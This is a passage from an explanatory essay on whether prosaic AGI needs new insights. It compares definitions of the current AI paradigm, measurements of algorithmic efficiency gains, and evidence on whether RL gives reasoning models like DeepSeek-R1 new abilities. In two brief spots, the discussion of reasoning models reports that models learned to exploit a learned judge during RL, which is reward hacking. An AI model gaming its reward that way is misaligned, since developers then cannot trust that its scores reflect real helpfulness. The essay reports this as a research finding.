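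A second group at Google DeepMind defined the current paradigm much more narrowly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) describes it as pretraining large transformers on human data, followed by several stages of fine-tuning. The resulting model's parameters are frozen, so it stops learning when training ends, though developers can still improve its performance with long reasoning, retrieval and tools.

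They reported a fairly broad consensus that this would not be enough for human-level AGI. One of the missing capabilities they listed was continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its release. But they called it an "evolution" of the paradigm and reserved "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. The table compares how the two definitions treat possible future systems.

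| Possible future system | April 2025 definition | June 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model that uses tools | Inside | Inside |
| Transformer that keeps learning after release | Inside | Evolution |
| Language model built on Mamba instead of a transformer | Inside | Evolution |
| Large network trained by RL from the start, without human text | Inside | Paradigm shift |
| Network of spiking neurons, which signal in pulses as brain cells do, trained at large scale | Inside, probably | Paradigm shift |
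| Hand-written rules with almost no learning | Outside | Outside |
| Emulation of a person's brain | Outside | Outside |

Genewein and colleagues give "RL-based pretraining" as an example of what a paradigm shift might bring, but that is very nearly Christiano's 2016 recipe. An AGI built exactly as he first described would be a paradigm shift by the June 2026 definition. Shah and colleagues would place it within the current paradigm, since their examples of that paradigm include AlphaGo, which combined deep RL with search.

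Mamba shows that the line between an evolution of the current paradigm and a shift to a new one is blurred. When a text doubles in length, a transformer has to make about four times as many comparisons between words. Mamba's work only doubles, because it reads in sequence and carries forward a compressed summary. Genewein and colleagues discuss it among the evolutions even though its architecture is different. They treat robust internal world models, which are models of how an environment behaves, as a research direction within the evolution of the paradigm, while "explicit representations" of world models might come with a shift. An earlier chapter of the same report already includes continual learning in the current paradigm.

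These classifications are partly sociological. Genewein and colleagues count a topic as an evolution if it has a very large and active research community working with the biggest models. By that standard, an idea can stop being a potential paradigm shift because many researchers have started to work on it, so the definition moves with popularity, much as it moves with familiarity under the moving reading.

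The broad definition has the opposite fault. Almost any advance that gets more out of computation and data is an algorithmic innovation for learning or search, so the definition would probably have covered the transformer, human feedback and reasoning models before anyone invented them. Its breadth makes more sense as an aid to planning, because Shah and colleagues wanted safety methods that would still work if tools and agents changed. They wrote that a paradigm shift would force them to fundamentally reconsider their approach. Their plan is narrower than their definition because it concentrates on models that learn by gradient descent. It might not cover an AGI trained by some other search procedure, even if that AGI fit the definition.

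### Who moves the goalposts?

Defenders of prosaic AGI can be accused of saying that existing techniques would be enough, then adding each new technique to the list once it proved necessary or useful, first pretraining on text, then RL on checkable tasks, then agents. The accusation is fair against claims about "existing techniques" that name no year, such as AISafety.info's definition, because a claim that can be extended this way can't be proved wrong.

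Sceptics can make the same move in reverse. Suppose someone said in 2022 that language models would never prove an important new theorem. Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026 an AI-constructed proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The sceptic can reply that the systems of 2026 depend so much on RL and tools that they aren't really language models any more. That reply saves the prediction only by narrowing it to networks that do nothing except predict text, and no leading developer was planning to stop at those.

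Goertzel's definition has less room to move, because it explicitly included fine-tuned models and hybrids controlled by a language model. But even his wording fits less well now that developers may spend more computation on fine-tuning than on pretraining.

Changing a test is sometimes justified. If a system passes an exam that people had treated as a sign of general competence but can't do the job the exam was meant to stand for, the exam was a bad proxy and a better one is needed. A sceptic who says so should also admit that the original prediction failed.

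The next dispute may well be over continual learning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) questions the current practice of training models on one skill after another, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Either models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, which would make this training pointless, or they won't. Whether they do is a good test of capability, but it won't settle the argument about paradigms. If models do begin to learn on the job, defenders of prosaic AGI can call it an evolution of known methods, and sceptics can call it the new idea they always said was missing. Both sides will be able to say they were right unless they write down now what result would count against them.

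### Growing without being redefined

Defenders can answer part of the charge by pointing out that a research tradition can adopt new methods and still be the same tradition. Evolutionary biology absorbed genetics and then molecular biology, and biologists could still fairly call it Darwinian.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists who share a research programme keep a hard core of assumptions and revise a surrounding belt of auxiliary ones. He called a programme progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. In AI, the hard core might be the assumption that a large neural network, trained by gradient descent against a score, will become generally capable given enough computation and suitable data. The transformer, human feedback and RL on code would belong to the belt.

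Cotra's report is evidence that at least some of this growth was healthy. In 2020, when language models were only "a little bit useful" to programmers, she described RL on code that passes tests, which developers later made a standard part of training. Defenders therefore didn't add the method afterwards to rescue the claim. Long reasoning is a weaker case unless someone can point to an equally specific description from that time.

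The reply works only for people who committed themselves to a core. Those who claimed that deep learning will lead to AGI did so, since an AGI made of hand-written rules would refute them. The reply doesn't help those who claimed only that whatever the leading companies are doing will lead to AGI, because that claim has no core.

### What a testable claim needs

A testable claim about prosaic AGI needs a date that fixes which techniques counted as known, a list of changes developers can make while still using only those techniques, and a result that would refute the claim. The list should include more computation, more data, new training tasks and better settings. Whoever makes the claim must also state whether it includes continual learning and architectures like Mamba.

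Shah and colleagues came close to this. They limited their argument to the period up to 2030, defined the paradigm, and said they could be wrong if progress slowed to an indefinite crawl before AI became dangerous or if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Their definition is the weak part, because it permits nearly everything except expert systems and uploaded minds. Genewein and colleagues were more specific about the methods of 2026, but they gave no deadline and considered true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict.

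A claim that combines the strengths of both might read, "Pretrained transformers, fine-tuned with the methods published by the end of 2025, will become AGI without any change to how they learn after release, by the time someone has trained one with 2 × 10²⁹ operations." That is about 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4 took, and Shah and colleagues cite a study that found such a run feasible by 2030. The claim is false if someone completes the run and the model still can't do all the jobs on a list agreed in advance.

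The case is harder to judge if another developer reaches AGI first with an idea that was not on the list. That would refute a prediction that the first AGI will be prosaic, but not the claim that the listed techniques were sufficient, because they might have produced AGI a few years later. To find out, researchers would have to measure the new idea's compute-equivalent gain over the old methods. A tenfold gain would suggest that the idea was helpful but not necessary. If the old methods stopped improving no matter how much compute researchers added, that would be strong evidence that the idea was necessary.

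## How much of AI's progress came from new ideas?

The history of AI since 2012 offers a partial test, because researchers have measured the compute-equivalent gains of many ideas behind today's language models. Systems improved over those years partly because developers used far more computation for training, and partly because they got more out of each operation. New ideas should show up mainly in these efficiency gains. The size of the gains matters, and so does whether they came from many small refinements or from two or three breakthroughs, since the two patterns suggest different futures.

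### Measuring an idea in computation

The compute-equivalent gain *f*(*C*) can depend on the old method's computation *C* because some methods make better use of extra computation than others. Say that a language model's error, above the minimum that no training can remove, is *pC*^(−*r*) for the old method and *qC*^(−*s*) for the new one. The new method, with only *C*/*f*, matches the old one when

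*pC*^(−*r*) = *q*(*C*/*f*)^(−*s*), which gives *f*(*C*) = (*p*/*q*)^(1/*s*) × *C*^(1 − *r*/*s*).

The gain does not depend on *C* if *r* and *s* are equal, and it grows with *C* if *s* is larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured an *r* of 0.067 for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard recurrent design before the transformer, and an *s* of 0.093 for a modern transformer. With those exponents, the gain grows roughly as *C*^0.28, so a hundred times more computation makes it about 3.6 times larger.

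If the old method stops improving before it reaches the level in question, *f* is undefined. That would be the case for any idea essential to AGI.

### Looking for a factor of 22,000

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. The computation that developers used grew about 10 million-fold over roughly the same period.

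Gundlach and colleagues used ablation experiments to try to find which changes were responsible. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler one, retrained the network, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same error.

| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each attention step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 |
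| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | How error slopes become parameter updates | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the network keeps track of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The simple function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | A simpler way of normalising | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the step size changes during training | Under 1.05 |

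None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their individual gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a 2017-style transformer by reversing four kinds of change at once. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times more efficient, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient. When they included the move from LSTMs to transformers, the expected gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

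Their explanation is that the parts of a modern network suit each other. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the individual training curves gave 2.7 and 5.9, while the fitted lines gave 1.33 and 7.9. But both pairs fall short of the predictions.

Gundlach and colleagues then included generous estimates from other research for changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network processes each word), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor was still about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

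### Two changes that grow with scale

The tests so far had used tiny amounts of computation, so Gundlach and colleagues checked whether some gains become larger in bigger runs. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and plotted error against computation. The transformers' advantage over the LSTMs grew with computation, while the gap between modern and 2017-style transformers stayed about the same.

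Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Rebalancing data and model size, the 2022 correction that produced Chinchilla, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

Because the factors multiply, their shares of the total have to come from logarithms:

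(log₁₀ 352 + log₁₀ 3.7) / log₁₀ 3,360 = (2.547 + 0.568) / 3.526 ≈ 0.88.

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Even if small changes produced all of the missing part, the two large ones would still make up more than 70% of the total gain on the same scale.

This also means that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can come from scaling up an old algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only make it bigger. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025, a study that compares models with LSTMs will find seven years of steady algorithmic progress, although nobody has improved the algorithm since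 2018. In Gundlach and colleagues' figures, mixture-of-experts transformers that are scaled up over time seem to become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stay only twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

Small developers benefited much less. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in a decade.

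### How secure is the 88%?

The weakest step is the extrapolation. The compute budgets of 2023 were about five orders of magnitude larger than those of the biggest LSTM runs, so a small error in a slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain, originally estimated at 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. They report that the two large changes made up most of the progress in every case, so that finding is less sensitive to the extrapolation than the total is.

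Better settings might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The experiments didn't vary the training data, and they left out RL and everything else developers introduced after 2023.

In Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho thought that the paper's results lent "quite a bit of weight" to the argument about scale, but he did not want to rely too heavily on one paper. An earlier set of the paper's figures, extended to 10²³ operations, gave a gain of over 20,000. That is close to Ho's own estimate, but the paper's total varies so much that it is weak support for either number.

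Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on discovering fundamentally new architectures, because refining existing ones has helped so little. But two cases are weak evidence for this, and one of them was a correction to a budget, not a new architecture. They are more convincing when they warn that an idea whose benefit grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers may already have overlooked a published idea as important as the transformer.

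### The case for many small changes

Genewein and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that efficiency gains come largely from many incremental changes that add up, rather than from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They cite evidence from image classification, where the computation needed to match AlexNet, which won a major contest in 2012, has fallen by about a factor of three each year. For recent models, they cite a faster rate of about a factor of six each year, which Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) by placing scores from many benchmarks on one scale.

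Over five years, a sixfold yearly gain compounds to nearly 7,800-fold, while the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed compounds to about 41-fold. But the two studies cover different periods and measure different things. A model can improve on benchmarks without predicting text any better.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a version of the incremental view that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025. He said that every leading company regularly finds improvements, frequently small ones of about 1.2 times, sometimes medium ones of 2, and occasionally very large ones of 10. Ten small ones would multiply to a gain of about 6.2 times. The ablation results don't necessarily rule out multiplying gains this way, because they came from removing parts of a finished design. A company that tests each change on top of its latest system can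 multiply its gains more safely, because each measurement starts where the last one ended.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies work roughly this way, and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain comes from the larger run. If the company also tries the new methods with 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of only 2.5 times. Growing scale inflates the measured gain a little when the baseline is recent, but it can account for most of the gain when the baseline is an LSTM.

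The blog post questions Amodei's overall pace of fourfold a year, which would mean a gain of many thousandfold since 2018. It attributes less than a tenfold gain over that period to changes in the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the correction to its scaling. It suggests that some of the remainder is double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that they spend longer waiting for one another, and write better software to restore the old speed. The software is difficult to write, but counting both it and the extra chips as gains counts the same improvement twice.

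Both views may be right about different years. If we measure progress from LSTMs onward, the transformer is the main source of it. There has been no equally large change to the architecture since 2018, so progress since then must have come from something else.

### Better data

Much of AI's progress probably came from better training data. In his essay, Ho estimates that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, including gains from training after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. He is suspicious of this estimate because it implies a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, even though their designs are not that different. Better data could explain some of that gain. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the progress that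 increased computation doesn't explain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves models.

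Better data brought a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would give a 44-fold gain, but the newest recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The separate gains overstate the combined one, as they did in the ablation experiments.

Patel and Han give good reasons not to dismiss the work on models. In their view, its main contribution was making large training runs possible. As networks grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow. Many innovations removed such limits without reducing the number of operations. Careful filtering may also matter more for small networks, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, than for large ones. Most of the datasets they tested were drawn from the same web crawl, so this source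 of improvement is finite unless synthetic text can extend it.

Training a model with the performance of GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat reached that level for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware, and 8 to better data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to the total, but they show how a 600-fold drop in cost could happen without any single idea behind it.

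Selecting better text is hardly a new insight into intelligence. The 2016 Edge essay had already suggested that data might be the missing ingredient, and a programmer at the time would have understood an instruction to select better text. Building a classifier that does this well took skill and many experiments.

### Progress without much larger runs

The most recent evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published a history of Anthropic's pretraining results on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study whose advice on data and model size Chinchilla later corrected. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as Radar Digital's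 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023, so these models used less than five times as much. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which would have taken them past 10²⁷ operations by 2026. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN says that Anthropic's figure includes RL as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov cautioned in a comment that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more.

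Kaplan's evidence counts against the idea that efficiency gains come mainly from scaling up old breakthroughs, because if training runs hardly grow, an advantage that depends on scale hardly grows either. Ho had already noticed that capabilities were improving without much growth in training computation, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. RL is another explanation. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities. Most of their improvement came after pretraining, so a measure of pretraining efficiency would have missed it.

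Computation still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A single training run can use a modest amount because developers have learned from thousands of earlier runs how to do it well. He expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post. If so, forecasts like Cotra's are wrong to focus on when someone can afford one enormous run.

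### Scaling alone and no new insights

AI therefore improved through better methods as well as scaling. Even with the lower total of 3,360, better methods supplied about a third of the growth in effective computation (actual computation multiplied by efficiency) over the decade to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Scaling supplied most of the rest, but the two are hard to separate because much of the transformer's advantage appeared only in large training runs. In 2026 the balance seems to have shifted further towards methods.

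But a gain in efficiency is not by itself a fundamental insight. To match a notable 2023 model trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, a developer who had stayed with LSTMs and the old balance of data and model size would have needed about 3,360 times as many, or 4 × 10²⁵, roughly twice what GPT-4 took. If the extrapolation holds, the better methods saved an enormous amount of money, but a very rich developer could have matched that model without them. Matching GPT-4 with LSTMs would have been far beyond anyone's budget, because the efficiency gap widens with scale.

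Whether the record of AI progress counts for or against prosaic AGI depends mostly on whether the transformer, the largest advance, was a new idea. The transformer was foreseeable by late 2016, but researchers added attention to translation networks only in 2014. Someone who claimed in 2012 that known techniques were enough would therefore have left out the most valuable idea of the next decade. The later changes that researchers have measured were corrections, refinements and better data, all of which Christiano expected developers to need.

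This evidence supports his position, but it has a large gap. Compute-equivalent gains compare methods that can all reach the same result given enough compute, so they are of little use for measuring abilities that older systems lacked altogether. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts human feedback, long reasoning and tool use in a separate category of changes that no efficiency figure really captures.

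## Did reasoning models require a new insight?

Reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning (RL), account for some of the progress that efficiency figures measure poorly. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 but published few details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), and *Nature* published a version of the paper that September.

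### How a reasoning model learns

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It applied RL to this model directly, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. Training repeated four steps:

1. The model receives a problem, with an instruction to reason first and then answer. It writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
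2. A program checks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. It ignores the quality of the reasoning.
3. Correct attempts earn a reward, and so do attempts that follow the required layout.
4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable.

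The algorithm measures "better than average" by comparing the attempts at one problem with each other. If attempt *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is correct. The rewards, excluding the one for layout, are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct attempt would get an advantage of only 0.58. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

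DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these updates with 32 problems in each, so R1-Zero learned from more than five million attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer, its accuracy reached 86.7%. Its attempts grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek hadn't rewarded these habits directly, so they presumably spread because attempts that contained them were more often right.

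R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made the better-known R1 by adding thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more fine-tuning and further RL. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, so nearly all of the improvement in competition mathematics had already come from the simple procedure.

### New ability or old ability?

RL may have taught R1-Zero to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have made the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to determine which happened by giving the original model, before RL, many attempts at each problem. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 2% chance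 on each attempt gives a 92% chance over 128 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models did better when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

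RL can make a model more accurate on average while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the original model solves about 96% of such problems, while the trained model solves only half.

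Some of the original model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing blindly 1,024 times would hit the right one 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the AIME problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge clearly. That is a tiny sample, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Pass@*k* also doesn't measure how varied a model's solutions are, and reading a few of them doesn't fix that. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that two models with the same success rate get the same score even if one has several ways of solving a problem and the other has only one.

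*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue's view for short training runs. It examined 29 problems that a model solved only after RL, but the original model could solve every one within 64 attempts. Most of the early change was in formatting, while longer training also modestly improved the reasoning itself.

The advantage formula helps explain why RL so often fails to extend the range of problems a model can solve. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and the model learns nothing from groups without one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a teacher model write solutions to a few problems at the edge of the student's ability before each of three rounds of RL. Pass@256 rose by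 an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher supplied the missing solutions, so this is only evidence that RL can consolidate a new method once the model has been shown it.

ProRL, a 2025 study, responded to Yue's argument by running RL for longer. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the longer training extended what models could solve on tasks where the original models did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. That paper also reports its own test, in which training in stages brought a model to 100% on a family of artificial problems that called for unfamiliar strategies. These results count against any general claim that RL can't extend what a model can solve. But both studies started from pretrained language models, and it is hard to rule out that the pretraining data included something similar to the test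 problems.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) addressed that doubt by controlling the pretraining too. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a game of rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn *ae* into *c*, and another might turn *bc* into *a*. RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more tokens than that, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning *bae* straight into *a*.

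At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. They saw the model first improve at single rules and only later combine them into valid shortcuts that it reused. They then repeated the central result with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts. Before this training, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts.

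This is the best evidence that RL can build strategies that a model almost never produces on its own. But with a higher token limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time, so RL added a much shorter route made of familiar steps. RL also needed the right pretraining data. When the researchers kept the total number of reducing steps the same but made them less likely to follow one another, the shortcuts mostly failed to appear.

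**Why the studies disagree.** In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the original model can do. If it sometimes produces whole solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but never puts them together, RL might teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every step still learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. After they were given a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps, RL improved them substantially.

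Earlier training can also affect whether RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to a partly pretrained model and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems. When the same model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their main mathematics experiments and still saw the range of solvable problems shrink.

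DeepSeek's experience fits Qu's account. Its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed, and the method began to work only with larger ones. DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data also contained a lot of written reasoning, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models. To check whether R1-Zero was only imitating o1, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the conventionally fine-tuned version. The method therefore works without o1's answers to copy, though it probably needs a model already well trained in mathematics.

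Whichever side is right, DeepSeek's model is no less prosaic, because the company's researchers didn't have to know the strategies themselves to build it. If RL only brings out old ability, that ability came from pretraining. If RL builds new strategies, trial and error found them, as one would expect from Christiano's 2016 recipe.

### Applying the five tests

Reasoning models taught researchers that rewarding only the final answer can be enough for a large model to develop habits of checking and revising. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses the term "key insight" for a related discovery, that computation spent on thinking can substitute for computation spent on training. These are useful facts about language models, but neither explains what reasoning is or why the method works. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but found that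 steps are hard to define and hard to judge, and that models learned to exploit the judge. The simpler method worked better, as a believer in prosaic AGI would have hoped.

In the 2016 post, Christiano wrote that superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely be trained by RL, because taking other methods past the human level would require new ideas. His prediction is good evidence of continuity. The idea of having models write out their reasoning came later. By 2022, researchers had shown that language models do better when a prompt asks them to think step by step. The same year, a method called STaR trained models on their own reasoning whenever it led to a correct answer, according to Abdulsalam and colleagues. STaR is close to DeepSeek's loop, except that it learns only from successes. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also talked before reasoning models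 arrived of combining the strengths of AlphaGo with those of language models.

Even so, few people seem to have predicted how well long written reasoning would work. Reasoning models still count as foreseeable in 2022, because the test is only whether someone could have named the idea. Whether they were foreseeable in 2016 is arguable.

Reasoning models needed no new architecture, and they still learn by gradient descent. DeepSeek's algorithm simplifies one from 2017. The older version trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. DeepSeek's version instead uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. This saves a lot of memory, but few people would call it a new theory of learning. R1 also belongs to Goertzel's class, which included fine-tuned language models.

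Reasoning models look most like a breakthrough when judged by their effect on performance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. A tenfold gain is large for one change, but it also suggests that scaling up the old method could have produced similar scores. The estimate covers only early reasoning models and subjects where answers are easy to check.

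It also leaves out the second way to use computation that these models opened up. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 improved both with more RL and with more time to think about each question. Developers could already improve an ordinary model's answers by sampling many and taking a vote, but the gains were small. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, 64 votes raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because separate attempts can't build on one another. R1 can detect a mistake and go back. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 also wrote more for harder problems, from under 7,000 tokens on the simpler ones to over 18,000 on the hardest. The drawback is that someone has to pay for this extra computation every time the model answers.

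Byrnes trusted language models partly because they mostly produce what a human would have written. DeepSeek skipped human demonstrations because it suspected they would limit the model, so R1-Zero's training is a clear step from imitation towards trial and error. The size of that step depends on whether RL gives models new abilities, which is disputed. If Yue and colleagues are right, RL mostly selects among things the model had already learned from human text. If the 2026 rewriting experiment is a better guide to large models, RL can assemble strategies that no one demonstrated, and Byrnes's worry about safety is more serious.

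The training also revived the problem Christiano started from in 2016, which is that RL optimizes for rewards that are easy to calculate. R1-Zero worked because mathematics and code have such rewards. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use a learned judge, and it limited that part of R1's training to the last 400 steps because longer training led the model to exploit the judge. Written reasoning can also help safety, because people can read it for signs of trouble. By this test, the answer for reasoning models is therefore yes, for reasons that have little to do with how original the idea was.

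### The verdict depends on the date

Reasoning models needed no fundamentally new insight if "known techniques" means those of 2022. Pretrained transformers, step-by-step prompting, RL and automatic checking were all public, and STaR had already combined most of them. A competent programmer could have started from that description, although getting it to work at scale took much skill and money.

The answer is less clear on the fixed-date reading for 2016. Christiano named reinforcement learning (RL), the training method that turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, and his later remark about giving models "internal cognitive workspaces" is loosely similar to written reasoning. But DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that this kind of RL needs a strong pretrained model to start from, so the main gap between his recipe and R1 is pretraining on text, and reasoning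 models add a smaller gap.

If "prosaic" expands to include new methods as they become known, reasoning models have been prosaic since at least January 2025, when DeepSeek published instructions that others could follow. Any other published method would also count as prosaic under this definition.

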